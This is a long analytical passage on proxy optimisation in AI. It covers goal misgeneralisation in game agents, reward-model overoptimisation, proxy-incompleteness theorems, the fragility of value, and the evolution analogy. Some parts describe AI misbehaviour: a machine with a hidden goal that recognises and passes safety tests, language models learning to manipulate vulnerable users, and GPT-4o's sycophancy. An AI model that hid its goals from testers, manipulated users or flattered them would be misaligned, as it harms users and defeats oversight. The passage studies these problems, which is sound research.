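Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Randomising it in 2% of levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. This fits the inference about the band, where one unfamiliar choice outweighed many familiar ones. But when the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region near the corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still got it close to the cheese most of the time, so those mazes did little to separate the two goals.

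Before asking which goal an agent has, an observer might check whether it has one. The researchers tried this in a small grid by comparing two explanations of each path: that the agent was heading for a particular square, or that it was following arbitrary instructions. The comparison put the probability of being goal-directed above 99.9% for an agent that kept going to the old location of its goal, and at about 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide in advance how likely each goal is.

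These results show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but games this simple are weak evidence about how often it happens in much larger systems.

### Testing where the explanations disagree

The CoinRun agent's objective might have been to run to the right or to reach the tall wall at the right-hand end of the level. Either objective would produce the same behaviour when the wall blocks the way, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports running to the right.

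Machines can help find tests like this. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed a method called DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled examples but give different answers on new, unlabelled ones. A person then labels a few of the new examples, and the method keeps the classifier that gets them right. If each label ruled out half of the remaining classifiers, four labels would be enough to choose among ten.

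The company Aligned AI built a test for such methods out of pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces have "SAD", so a classifier could learn to use either the expression or the word. The unlabelled pictures include smiling faces marked "SAD", and labelling just one of those reveals which feature the designers meant. The test is a small version of Hibbard's problem with smiles and has the same weakness, because a person can easily say whether expressions or words should count but may not know whether someone who is smiling is happy.

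Disagreement tests also depend on which explanations the system generates. If all ten classifiers rely on some feature of the mouth, none of them represents real happiness, and the best one is still a proxy. For a powerful optimiser, the cases where the explanations disagree most may include hedonium or a galaxy of digital minds, which people don't know how to judge.

### Preferences inferred from language models

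Some of this testing is easy with language models, because researchers can describe thousands of unfamiliar situations to them and ask which they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. The fit was better for larger models. This is some evidence that larger models' answers follow a consistent pattern, but it doesn't show that the models would act to bring about the outcomes they favour.

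Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' apparent preferences and cultural values could also change substantially with the format of the question.

A model might choose option A 90% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when A comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 70%, which would appear in a fitted utility function as a moderate preference for A. A researcher who tested only one order would report either a strong preference or none, depending on the order. Researchers can easily average over both orders, but not over every possible wording, and different wordings may describe different choices.

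Even if a model's answers were perfectly stable, they would only show how it chooses between descriptions. The model may have learned from its training text what people usually say about saving lives or earning money, and repeat it when asked, without acting on it when it runs a business or writes code. Comparing its answers with its actions in realistic tasks would be better evidence, particularly in tasks where following the objective suggested by its answers would lead to different actions from following other plausible objectives.

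### Shared means, unsafe tests and recognised tests

Different objectives often lead to the same first steps, such as acquiring energy and land. If a machine spent twenty years on these steps before it could pursue its objective on a large scale, its behaviour in those years would not show which objective it had, just as the twenty familiar choices do not.

Hubinger and colleagues use cleaning robots to show how different objectives can lead to the same behaviour. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, and another's is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. Both clean well until the first discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again, and the second discovers that it can vacuum the soil from a potted plant. Giving each robot the right opportunity would therefore reveal its objective. A third robot's objective is for as little matter as possible to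 exist, and it cleans because it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt. Its behaviour would change once it learned that the dirt still exists, even if nothing in the room had changed. An observer therefore can't identify the robot's objective without also knowing what it believes.

The most informative tests may be too dangerous to run. Nobody can safely give a powerful machine the means to convert a planet into hedonium to see whether it does. A simulation or a small-scale version is safer, but the machine may behave differently when its actions have real consequences or when it has more power. An experiment with a few simulated villagers would put the machine in a new setting, but happiness and population might not diverge there as they would across a galaxy.

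A machine may also recognise that it is being tested. Hubinger and colleagues describe a machine that understands its training objective well enough to pursue it during training, but only as a means to some other goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine has such a hidden goal, and that a machine without one passes a safety test 99% of the time. If a machine with a hidden goal nearly always recognises the test and so passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a hidden goal only to about 9.6%. If it can't recognise the test and passes just 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.6%. A failure is strong evidence of a hidden goal in the second case and still useful evidence in the first, so testing is worthwhile even when a pass proves little.

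Examining a machine's internal workings could provide evidence about its objective that its behaviour can't. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to maximise from the one it uses to search for plans, if it searches at all. Behaviour can reveal only the first. Evolved animals, for instance, can behave as if they were maximising the goals that Lehmann, Alger and Weibull derived, even if nothing in the animals represents those goals.

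But internal evidence also needs careful interpretation. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose its actions and another, called the critic, that estimated how much reward it could expect. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not clearly change them. Anyone who inferred the agent's objective from these estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

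## How far proxies part from welfare as optimisation grows

Which objective a machine has learned matters less if all the likely ones would lead to good results. That depends on how welfare relates to each proxy among the few options that score highest on it, and a correlation measured across ordinary options is weak evidence about the highest-scoring ones.

### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose each option has a proxy score and a level of welfare, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. A machine examines some number of options and picks the one with the highest proxy score. If the relationship between score and welfare is the same at every score, the expected welfare of the chosen option is 0.8 times its score.

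Suppose instead that welfare equals the proxy score for every option scoring below 3, but is −15 for the one option in 740 that scores higher. The correlation is still about 0.8.

| Options examined | Proxy score of the best | Expected welfare, steady relationship | Expected welfare, collapse above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | −10.4 |
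| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.9 | −15 |

In the steady case, the gap between proxy and welfare doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 as the search grows from 100 options to a million. Welfare still rises, so searching harder is worthwhile. In the other case, searching harder is disastrous, and checking 100 options at random would probably not reveal the problem, because seven times out of eight none of them would score above 3, and proxy and welfare would match perfectly.

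Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan prove in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) how much a correlation can guarantee by itself. Applied to this example, their result is:

gain in welfare ≥ 0.8 × (gain in proxy) − 0.6 × √χ²

Here χ² measures how far selection has shifted the machine's choices from ordinary ones. The right-hand side is just above zero for the best of nine options and just below zero for the best of ten. A correlation of 0.8 therefore guarantees some improvement only when the search is very mild. To guarantee improvement from a stronger search, we need to know more about the errors.

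### Rare, very large errors

Search can also become useless without a sudden collapse if the proxy occasionally contains an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, with heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

Suppose the proxy is welfare plus an independent error. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.75, the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with welfare, and an option that scores above 10 on the proxy has an expected welfare of about 6.5. If the error instead exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³, an option that scores above 10 has an expected welfare of only about 0.3, and one that scores above 100 has about 0.03. Expected welfare falls because huge errors are much more common than exceptional welfare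 under this second distribution, so a huge score is nearly always due to error.

This matters when developers train language models on people's judgments of answers. They do this through a reward model, which learns to predict those judgments and then scores the language model's answers. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model, so training maximises

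average reward − *β* × (KL divergence from the original model)

KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, and averages this over the new model's answers. The number *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if rewards are heavy-tailed. Under the 1/*x*³ rule, one in a billion of the original model's answers gets a reward above 1,000. A new model could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before, which would raise the average reward by about 15 for a KL divergence of 0.15. If instead one in 100,000 of its answers had a reward above a million, the average reward would still rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003. The penalty almost disappears, and users are no better off because nearly all the answers are the same as before.

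The result reverses if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed. Developers can then raise true value as far as they like by weakening the penalty, provided true value has no ceiling.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of random and model-written texts with two open reward models, of about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model would score too highly. If a language model gave the best text they found as 1% of its answers, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. This is reassuring about those two reward models, although the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

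Even when errors have light tails, optimising the proxy may not raise welfare, because errors in real reward models probably depend on the quality of the answer. If only mediocre options, with welfare between −1 and 1, have errors, and those errors are fairly large, the highest scores all go to mediocre options, however many options the machine examines.

Developers can prevent heavy tails by putting a ceiling and a floor on the reward, but this can create a new error. A trading system with such limits would have no incentive to stop a large loss from becoming a ruinous one. As objectives, a survey of happiness from 0 to 10 has limits built in, whereas an estimate of total future welfare has none. An estimate of how much a new kind of digital mind feels could be wrong by a factor of billions, so an optimiser that compared many such estimates might mostly be selecting for errors in them.

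### Leaving something out

A proxy can also leave out some of the things that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with several features, such as health and friendship. People want more of each feature, and each has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one feature means less of another. The proxy that the machine optimises rises with some of the features and leaves out at least one.

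If the machine's optimisation settles on a final state, every feature its proxy leaves out must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could reduce that feature a little and use the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes.

The harm from optimising a proxy depends on how far the features it leaves out can fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), where welfare is *x* + *y* and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.3 of each, for a welfare of 6.6. A machine that maximises only happiness reduces beauty to its minimum of 0 and raises happiness to 4.25, so welfare is also 4.25. That is a loss for people who started with 3 of each, but a small gain for those who started with 2 of each. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and welfare would drop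 to −5.7.

The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper gives the exact condition for unlimited damage. The condition is that, for any level of welfare, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set, so going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If this holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any ignored feature, a low enough minimum for that feature guarantees that the machine will eventually push welfare below whatever level we choose. If it doesn't hold, there is no such guarantee.

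Neth finds this condition too weak because the real minimum may not be very low, as in the example where beauty stops at 0. He also finds it too strong because it excludes every measure of welfare that has a worst possible value, and proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a simpler condition, that some feature the proxy ignores is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, optimising the proxy must eventually leave us worse off than we are now.

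That condition seems plausible for most proxies for human welfare. A machine's objective might ignore people's freedom, for example, and most people would consider a world with no freedom worse than the present one, however pleasant it was. A hedonist would disagree, but could say the same about a world with no happiness if the objective ignored happiness instead.

These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would begin. NeurIPS's summary of its reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), also mentions a concern about whether the paper's results apply to current real-world settings.

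Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave the features that the proxy omits exactly as they are. Alternatively, people could keep replacing the proxy with one based on whichever features matter most at the time, as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Neth points out that people would have to measure the things they adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. He prefers to stop the machine as soon as things seem to be getting worse. People would then need only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but the machine has to let them stop it, and the harm has to become visible before it is irreversible.

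### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a machine about their preferences before it could safely maximise a fixed objective. The objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the machine has enough information about its environment to work out how to maximise the score.

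Marklund and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the best result that could be expected from a machine that acts without any information about the world or people's preferences. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best result that could be expected from a very capable machine that maximises an objective unrelated to people's preferences. Such a machine would probably rearrange the world into something worthless. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these baselines.

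To reach the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about people's preferences:

(1/*p*) × D(*T*, *B*)

*T* is the threshold, and *B* is the average result of maximising the unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. *D* is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *T* and one that lands heads with probability *B*. *D* grows as *B* gets closer to zero. Each outcome has some chance that a fully informed machine could bring it about, averaged over the environments the machine might face. The last term, attainability (*p*), is the largest of these chances.

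Suppose *T* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.001, so that *D* is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. *D* is divided by *p* because describing one safe outcome is useless if that outcome turns out to be impossible. Designers have to list roughly 1/*p* alternatives for at least one to be possible.

Four billion bits is only 500 megabytes, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be too large to meet, because an outcome is a complete history of what the machine observes, and specifying one might take terabytes. But for D to reach a terabyte with the same threshold, *B* would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. It could be that small if almost every possible history is meaningless noise, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

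The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. But human preferences over similar outcomes are related. For example, someone who objects to torture in one village will also object to it in the next.

A second theorem partly relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Every outcome in a group has the same value, but the groups are still independent, and *p* becomes the chance of reaching any outcome in the easiest group. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* could remain tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This argument is the weakest step in applying the theorem to real preferences, because if a group is as broad as "people stay alive and free", some outcome in it will nearly always be possible. With *p* equal to 1, the minimum in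 the example falls from 4 billion bits to 4. How well a machine can generalise from the preferences it has seen therefore matters a great deal, and the paper leaves most of that question to future work.

Their third theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that designers penalise the machine for departing from harmless default behaviour, and that some defaults sometimes turn out better than others. Then, however little information the designers can provide, optimising some proxy with some limited strength does better than the uninformed baseline. Quantilisers rest on a similar idea. The theorem doesn't give a method for finding the right strength, or the size of the improvement.

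None of this shows that present AI systems will cause a catastrophe. Many of them don't explicitly maximise a fixed objective after training, and designers can update an objective as they see its effects. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge both points, though they note a worry that trained systems might behave as if maximising something.

### Whether value is fragile

Long before these theorems, Yudkowsky similarly argued in "Value is Fragile", a 2009 essay reprinted on Read the Sequences, that a future could lose all its worth if the minds shaping it lacked just one part of human values. Minds without boredom might repeat a single excellent experience for ever, and minds that didn't value consciousness might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He thought this was true of more than one part of human values, but not of every part.

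Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile* questions the claim. In the usual examples, the proxy omits something important altogether, which is a very particular way of being slightly wrong. Grace also expects machine learning to get closer to human values than a person writing a definition would. Nobody could describe a human face well enough to generate convincing new ones, but trained systems generate them easily. She also doubts that a single AI would quickly take over with values that nobody could ever correct.

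A small calculation supports her distinction. Suppose an optimiser divides 10 units of resources between *x* and *y*, and welfare is the square root of *xy*. The best division is 5 and 5, which gives a welfare of 5. An optimiser that gives *x* somewhat too much weight, by maximising *x*⁰·⁶*y*⁰·⁴, chooses 6 and 4, which lowers welfare by 2% to 4.9. An optimiser that ignores *y* chooses 10 and 0, which lowers welfare to zero.

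The calculation doesn't cover cases where the optimiser has the right list of features but a faulty concept of one of them, as Soares's opiate AI did.

Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) reconstructs the general argument for fragility. The argument starts from extremal Goodhart, the idea that the correlation between a slightly wrong objective and the right one breaks down under an extreme enough search. The world that scores highest on the wrong objective should then be no better on average than a world picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worthless, so the optimiser's world probably will be too.

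Carlsmith observes that this argument needs much more detail about when and why the correlation breaks down. A world chosen for its high score also isn't random, since one that maximises pleasure contains a great deal of pleasure, even if it contains nothing else.

He also applies the argument to people. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and may prefer an empty universe. The two groups have similar bodies, brains and habits of thought, yet they would do very different things with unlimited power. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a future of experience machines, which Yudkowsky considers ruined. If any small difference in values is fatal, each of us can trust only ourselves, and perhaps only for today, since reading a book tomorrow might change our values.

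Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks plenty of people would create a future far better than one ruled by an arbitrary goal, although he says nobody has shown that human values would converge if people reflected on them. His argument seems a good reason to doubt that every small error destroys all value, but a weaker reason to relax about AI, because people with different values have only lived together when none of them had the power to optimise a galaxy.

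### Over-optimisation in language models

Experiments can test much milder optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, in place of human judgments. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgments, then optimised answers against them. One method was to have a language model write *n* answers and keep the one that the smaller reward model scored highest.

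The true score first rose and then fell. For this method, the gain in the true score closely followed the formula

*d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, for example, the true gain would peak at about 150 answers. With a million answers, it would be only about 38% of the peak.

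Larger reward models, trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. Under reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score the model reached at a given distance from the original model. The setup is artificial, since the "true" score came from a model of human judgment. Still, the result is good evidence that welfare need not rise steadily the way it does in the normal example. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward models' errors depended on the quality of the answers, because light-tailed, independent errors would not have caused the fall.

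A good average can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others well. A developer who checked a small random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

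### Approval and engagement

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

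People can rate flattering advice highly even when it affects them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. Both experiments measured intentions, so they don't show that anyone's relationships or happiness suffered.

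Social media companies have optimised a different proxy, engagement, for much longer. Their systems predict which posts users will click, share or reply to, and show them more of those. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking in early 2023 with a chronological feed, using the feeds of about 800 people. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, but they slightly preferred its choices across all topics.

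The researchers then ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. What people say they want is therefore also an imperfect proxy for welfare.

The effect of all this on happiness seems to be small so far. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their reported wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. The typical user had wanted about $100 to do it. In larger experiments before the 2020 American election, which Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. A change of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. These experiments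 removed the whole platform, including messages from friends, so they can't isolate the effect of the ranking. A feed that used a better proxy might make people happier than leaving does.

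## What humans did when their environment changed

The experiments on language models and social media cover weeks or months, while natural selection shaped people over a far longer period. People have since changed their surroundings almost completely. Many writers on AI therefore treat human history as the best real example of an optimisation process that produced agents with their own goals, though they disagree about whether it went well.

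### Why selection favours proxies

Yudkowsky asks in *Thou Art Godshatter* why humans have any motive except inclusive genetic fitness. A woman with only that motive would look after her grandchildren until illness made her a net burden, and would then kill herself. Part of the answer is that people have understood natural selection for less than two centuries, so nobody could have reasoned this way until recently. An animal can act on hunger or desire without understanding genes.

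In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) tested a version of this idea with simulated animals. Each animal learned during its life to collect as much reward as it could, and its fitness was the amount of food it ate. The researchers searched for the reward that gave the highest average fitness across many environments.

In one experiment, a bird lives in a small grid with three corridors. A worm sits at the end of one of them, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans carefully but has a flawed picture of the world, because it assumes that what it can see at the moment is all it needs to know. Its reward at each step is

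*a* × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *b* × (1 − 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second part rewards novelty.

| Reward | Weight on eating, *a* | Weight on novelty, *b* | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

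The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because it expected worms in places where it had eaten before. It did much worse than a bird that wandered at random. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on food, which kept the bird checking all the corridors. Adding potentials to the reward, as in the granary example, would not have helped, because potentials leave the best plan unchanged and the fault was in the bird's planning.

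The other experiment used a grid with two boxes, whose positions changed from one life to the next. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the animal opened the box and ate the food on the next step. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the animal's life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards. The best one made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05), so the animal practised opening boxes long before they contained food. Some other rewards made animals open boxes even more often, but those animals didn't take the time to eat.

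These worlds are tiny, and the researchers chose the animals' limitations. In the box experiment, an animal that lived long enough in a stable environment could have learned the best behaviour from a reward only for eating. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by trying to, but for anyone else it helps to value things like food and sex directly.

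A reward that suits a limited learner can become a bad one when the environment changes. Suppose a new worm appeared in the same place at every step. A bird that stayed there and ate would receive a reward of 0.147 per step, because constant repetition brings no reward for novelty. A bird that toured the grid, repeating each action only every tenth step, would receive about 0.89 per step from novelty alone. The best reward for the old environment would therefore lead the bird away from unlimited food. Biologists call it evolutionary mismatch when a trait that helped in the environment where it evolved does harm in a new one.

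### Whether people have abandoned fitness

Soares and Yudkowsky think people pursue proxies for fitness and drop fitness itself when technology allows. They give several examples in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, although someone who wanted to spread their genes would gladly pay the bank. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children. Soares and Yudkowsky also imagine a safe treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other machinery that prevents disease. They expect parents would eventually be glad for their children to have it, which would show that people care about children and not genes.

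Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, considers the same history an enormous success. He estimates that humans have more than 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. He thinks only the result counts, so it doesn't matter that few people consciously pursue fitness. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of other, extinct intelligent species, and nobody has found any.

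The absence of ruins from other technological species is weak evidence. As far as anyone knows, only one species has ever developed advanced technology, so there may have been no others that could fail in this way. And, as Cannell acknowledges, we couldn't be discussing the question if our ancestors had died out.

Several commenters on the essay objected that selection raises a gene's share of the population, not its number of copies. They are right about selection, as the earlier example of the gene that fouls the water showed. But a gene's share can't measure how well humanity as a whole has done, because no gene's share would change if everyone had twice as many children. Growth in head count, in turn, doesn't show whether a particular person is trying to spread their genes.

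| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Humans vastly outnumber other great apes | Head count |
| World population will peak and then fall | Head count |
| People who could raise many children choose to have few | Relative share |
| Groups with high fertility will replace groups with low fertility | Relative share |
| Parents would accept children without DNA | Motives, since the parents' genes would disappear on either measure |

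Cannell replies that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure, and that predictions of extinction can't be used to show that they have. This is fair as a point about history, but his standard for success is low because he mainly compares the result with extinction. An AI that left people alive and numerous while ignoring nearly everything else they cared about could meet that standard.

Kaj Sotala questions whether fitness was ever the target, arguing that selection favours particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. In England, selection favoured pale peppered moths until soot darkened the cities, then dark ones, then pale ones again when the air became cleaner. Selection likewise gave people a desire for sex, a desire for children, an urge to protect them, and many competing desires, all of which most people still have.

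He also doubts that modern contraception broke a link between sex and having children. People limited their families long before it existed, sometimes by killing newborns. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, the anthropologists Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 141 births, 54 of which ended in infanticide.

Sotala's argument works well against the idea that people suddenly acquired new goals, but less well against the idea that fitness explains the old ones. Dark moths spread because birds overlooked them, so survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour kept changing. Sotala accepts that behaviour can outlive its original purpose, and rejects only the stronger claim that people's behaviour now has nothing to do with that purpose.

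### Whether evolution resembles AI training

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that comparing human evolution with AI is misleading, however people behaved when their environment changed. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. People who expect one often point out that human abilities grew very fast once culture took off.

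Pope explains this growth by how little each generation used to inherit of what the last one learned. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in twenty years. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death, and selection made one small change to the genes per generation. Even if culture saves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers don't throw away billions of steps of learning for each one they keep, so he doesn't expect a similar jump in AI. He does think AI could improve quickly in other ways, for example by doing AI research.

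He also argues that ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than like one system trained in one environment and then used in another, because someone born today learns what to value from modern experiences.

Pope is right about this, but part of the training has stayed the same. The brain circuits that make sweetness or company rewarding evolved in older environments, and they now train people in supermarkets and on social media. In Singh and colleagues' terms, the reward has stayed nearly fixed while the environment has changed. Human history is therefore more like developers writing a reward that later proves inadequate than like a trained system misapplying what it has learned.

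Natural selection also couldn't correct someone who started to learn the wrong thing. Pope says that to repeat this failure, developers would have to build a learner whose own objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as their own training process, and leave it unsupervised. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, which puts more of the search inside the model. But developers still choose what to reward and can change it when they see the results.

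In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) traces much of this debate to different expectations about how future AI will learn. Optimists tend to imagine systems that learn mainly from human examples and feedback. These systems might apply human values to new cases quite easily, since judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about. Pessimists tend to imagine systems that come up with new ideas, test them and build on whatever works, as scientists do. Failed tests would correct such a system's mistaken beliefs, but nothing similar would correct its goals. We can't tell from human birth rates which kind of AI people will build.

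### Wealth and descendants

Birth rates can show whether people turn their resources into descendants. The United Nations estimated in its 2024 projections that women were having an average of about 2.3 children, compared with about 5 in the 1960s. More than half of countries were below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable without migration. The UN expected world population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to fall. South Korea's fertility rate was about 0.75 in 2024. If it stayed there, each generation would be little more than a third the size of the one before.

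This decline happened while people were getting richer and far fewer children were dying. Earlier, wealth often led to more descendants. Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton studied the wills of Englishmen from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest.

Small families could still be good for fitness if they produced richer children, who then had more children of their own. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. They followed several generations of descendants, measuring their number, educational success and income.

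People who had few children had more successful descendants, particularly if the parents were well off. But having few children did not lead to more descendants, and the number of children someone had strongly predicted how many descendants they eventually had. Parents who limited their families therefore raised their descendants' status but reduced their own genetic fitness.

This is some of the best evidence for Soares's side because it covers several generations and concerns relative share. However, it comes from one rich country with a generous welfare state, and family size was not randomly assigned. The link between wealth and number of children also persists in some places. Martin Kolk found that Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970 had more children if they earned more over their lives. But the differences are tiny compared with how many more children rich men could have if they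 tried to have as many as possible.

### Whether selection will raise fertility again

Low fertility could be temporary. People from large families tend to have slightly larger families themselves, through genes, upbringing or both, and they make up a growing share of each generation. Jason Collins and Lionel Page (2019) added this effect to the UN's forecasting model in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. In their projections, fertility in rich countries rises over time instead of settling at a low level, and world population grows larger than the UN expected.

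For example, suppose half of all women have three children and the other half have one, so the average is 2. Three quarters of the next generation come from the larger families. If daughters always copy their mothers, average fertility rises to 2.5 in the next generation and 2.8 in the one after that.

Samuel Arenberg and colleagues (2022) reply in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that children often don't copy their parents. Suppose large families have three children and small families have one, and 60% of daughters from large families have large families themselves, while all other daughters have small ones. If half of all children are girls and they all survive, each woman with a large family has an average of 1.5 daughters, of whom 0.9 have large families. The number of large families then falls by 10% a generation, and average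 fertility settles at 1.8 children per woman. In this example, at least two thirds of daughters from large families would have to copy their mothers to prevent a permanent decline.

Arenberg and colleagues add that fertility is falling even in groups that have large families. If those groups also drop below replacement, it won't matter how faithfully their children copy them. This doesn't rule out a recovery, since selection could eventually favour people who resist whatever is lowering birth rates. But that might take many generations, and both culture and technology can change a lot in one generation.

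A recovery would be a success by Cannell's measure, the number of copies of human genes. But it would mean that people with different desires had replaced today's people, not that today's people had been pursuing fitness.

### Whether children make people happier

If people have given up descendants for happiness, they may not have gained much. For *Happiness: Before and After the Kids*, Mikko Myrskylä and Rachel Margolis (2014) followed parents in Britain and Germany. They compared each person's happiness at different times, so the results aren't skewed if happier people are more likely to become parents. Happiness rose around the birth of a first child and then returned to its earlier level. A second child brought a smaller rise, and a third brought none.

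Rayo and Becker's model predicts this return to the earlier level. The return also means that the three objectives can conflict in an ordinary family. A third child increases the population and usually the parents' genetic fitness, but on average doesn't make the parents any happier. An optimiser that maximised total happiness would also have to count the child's happiness, which these surveys don't measure.

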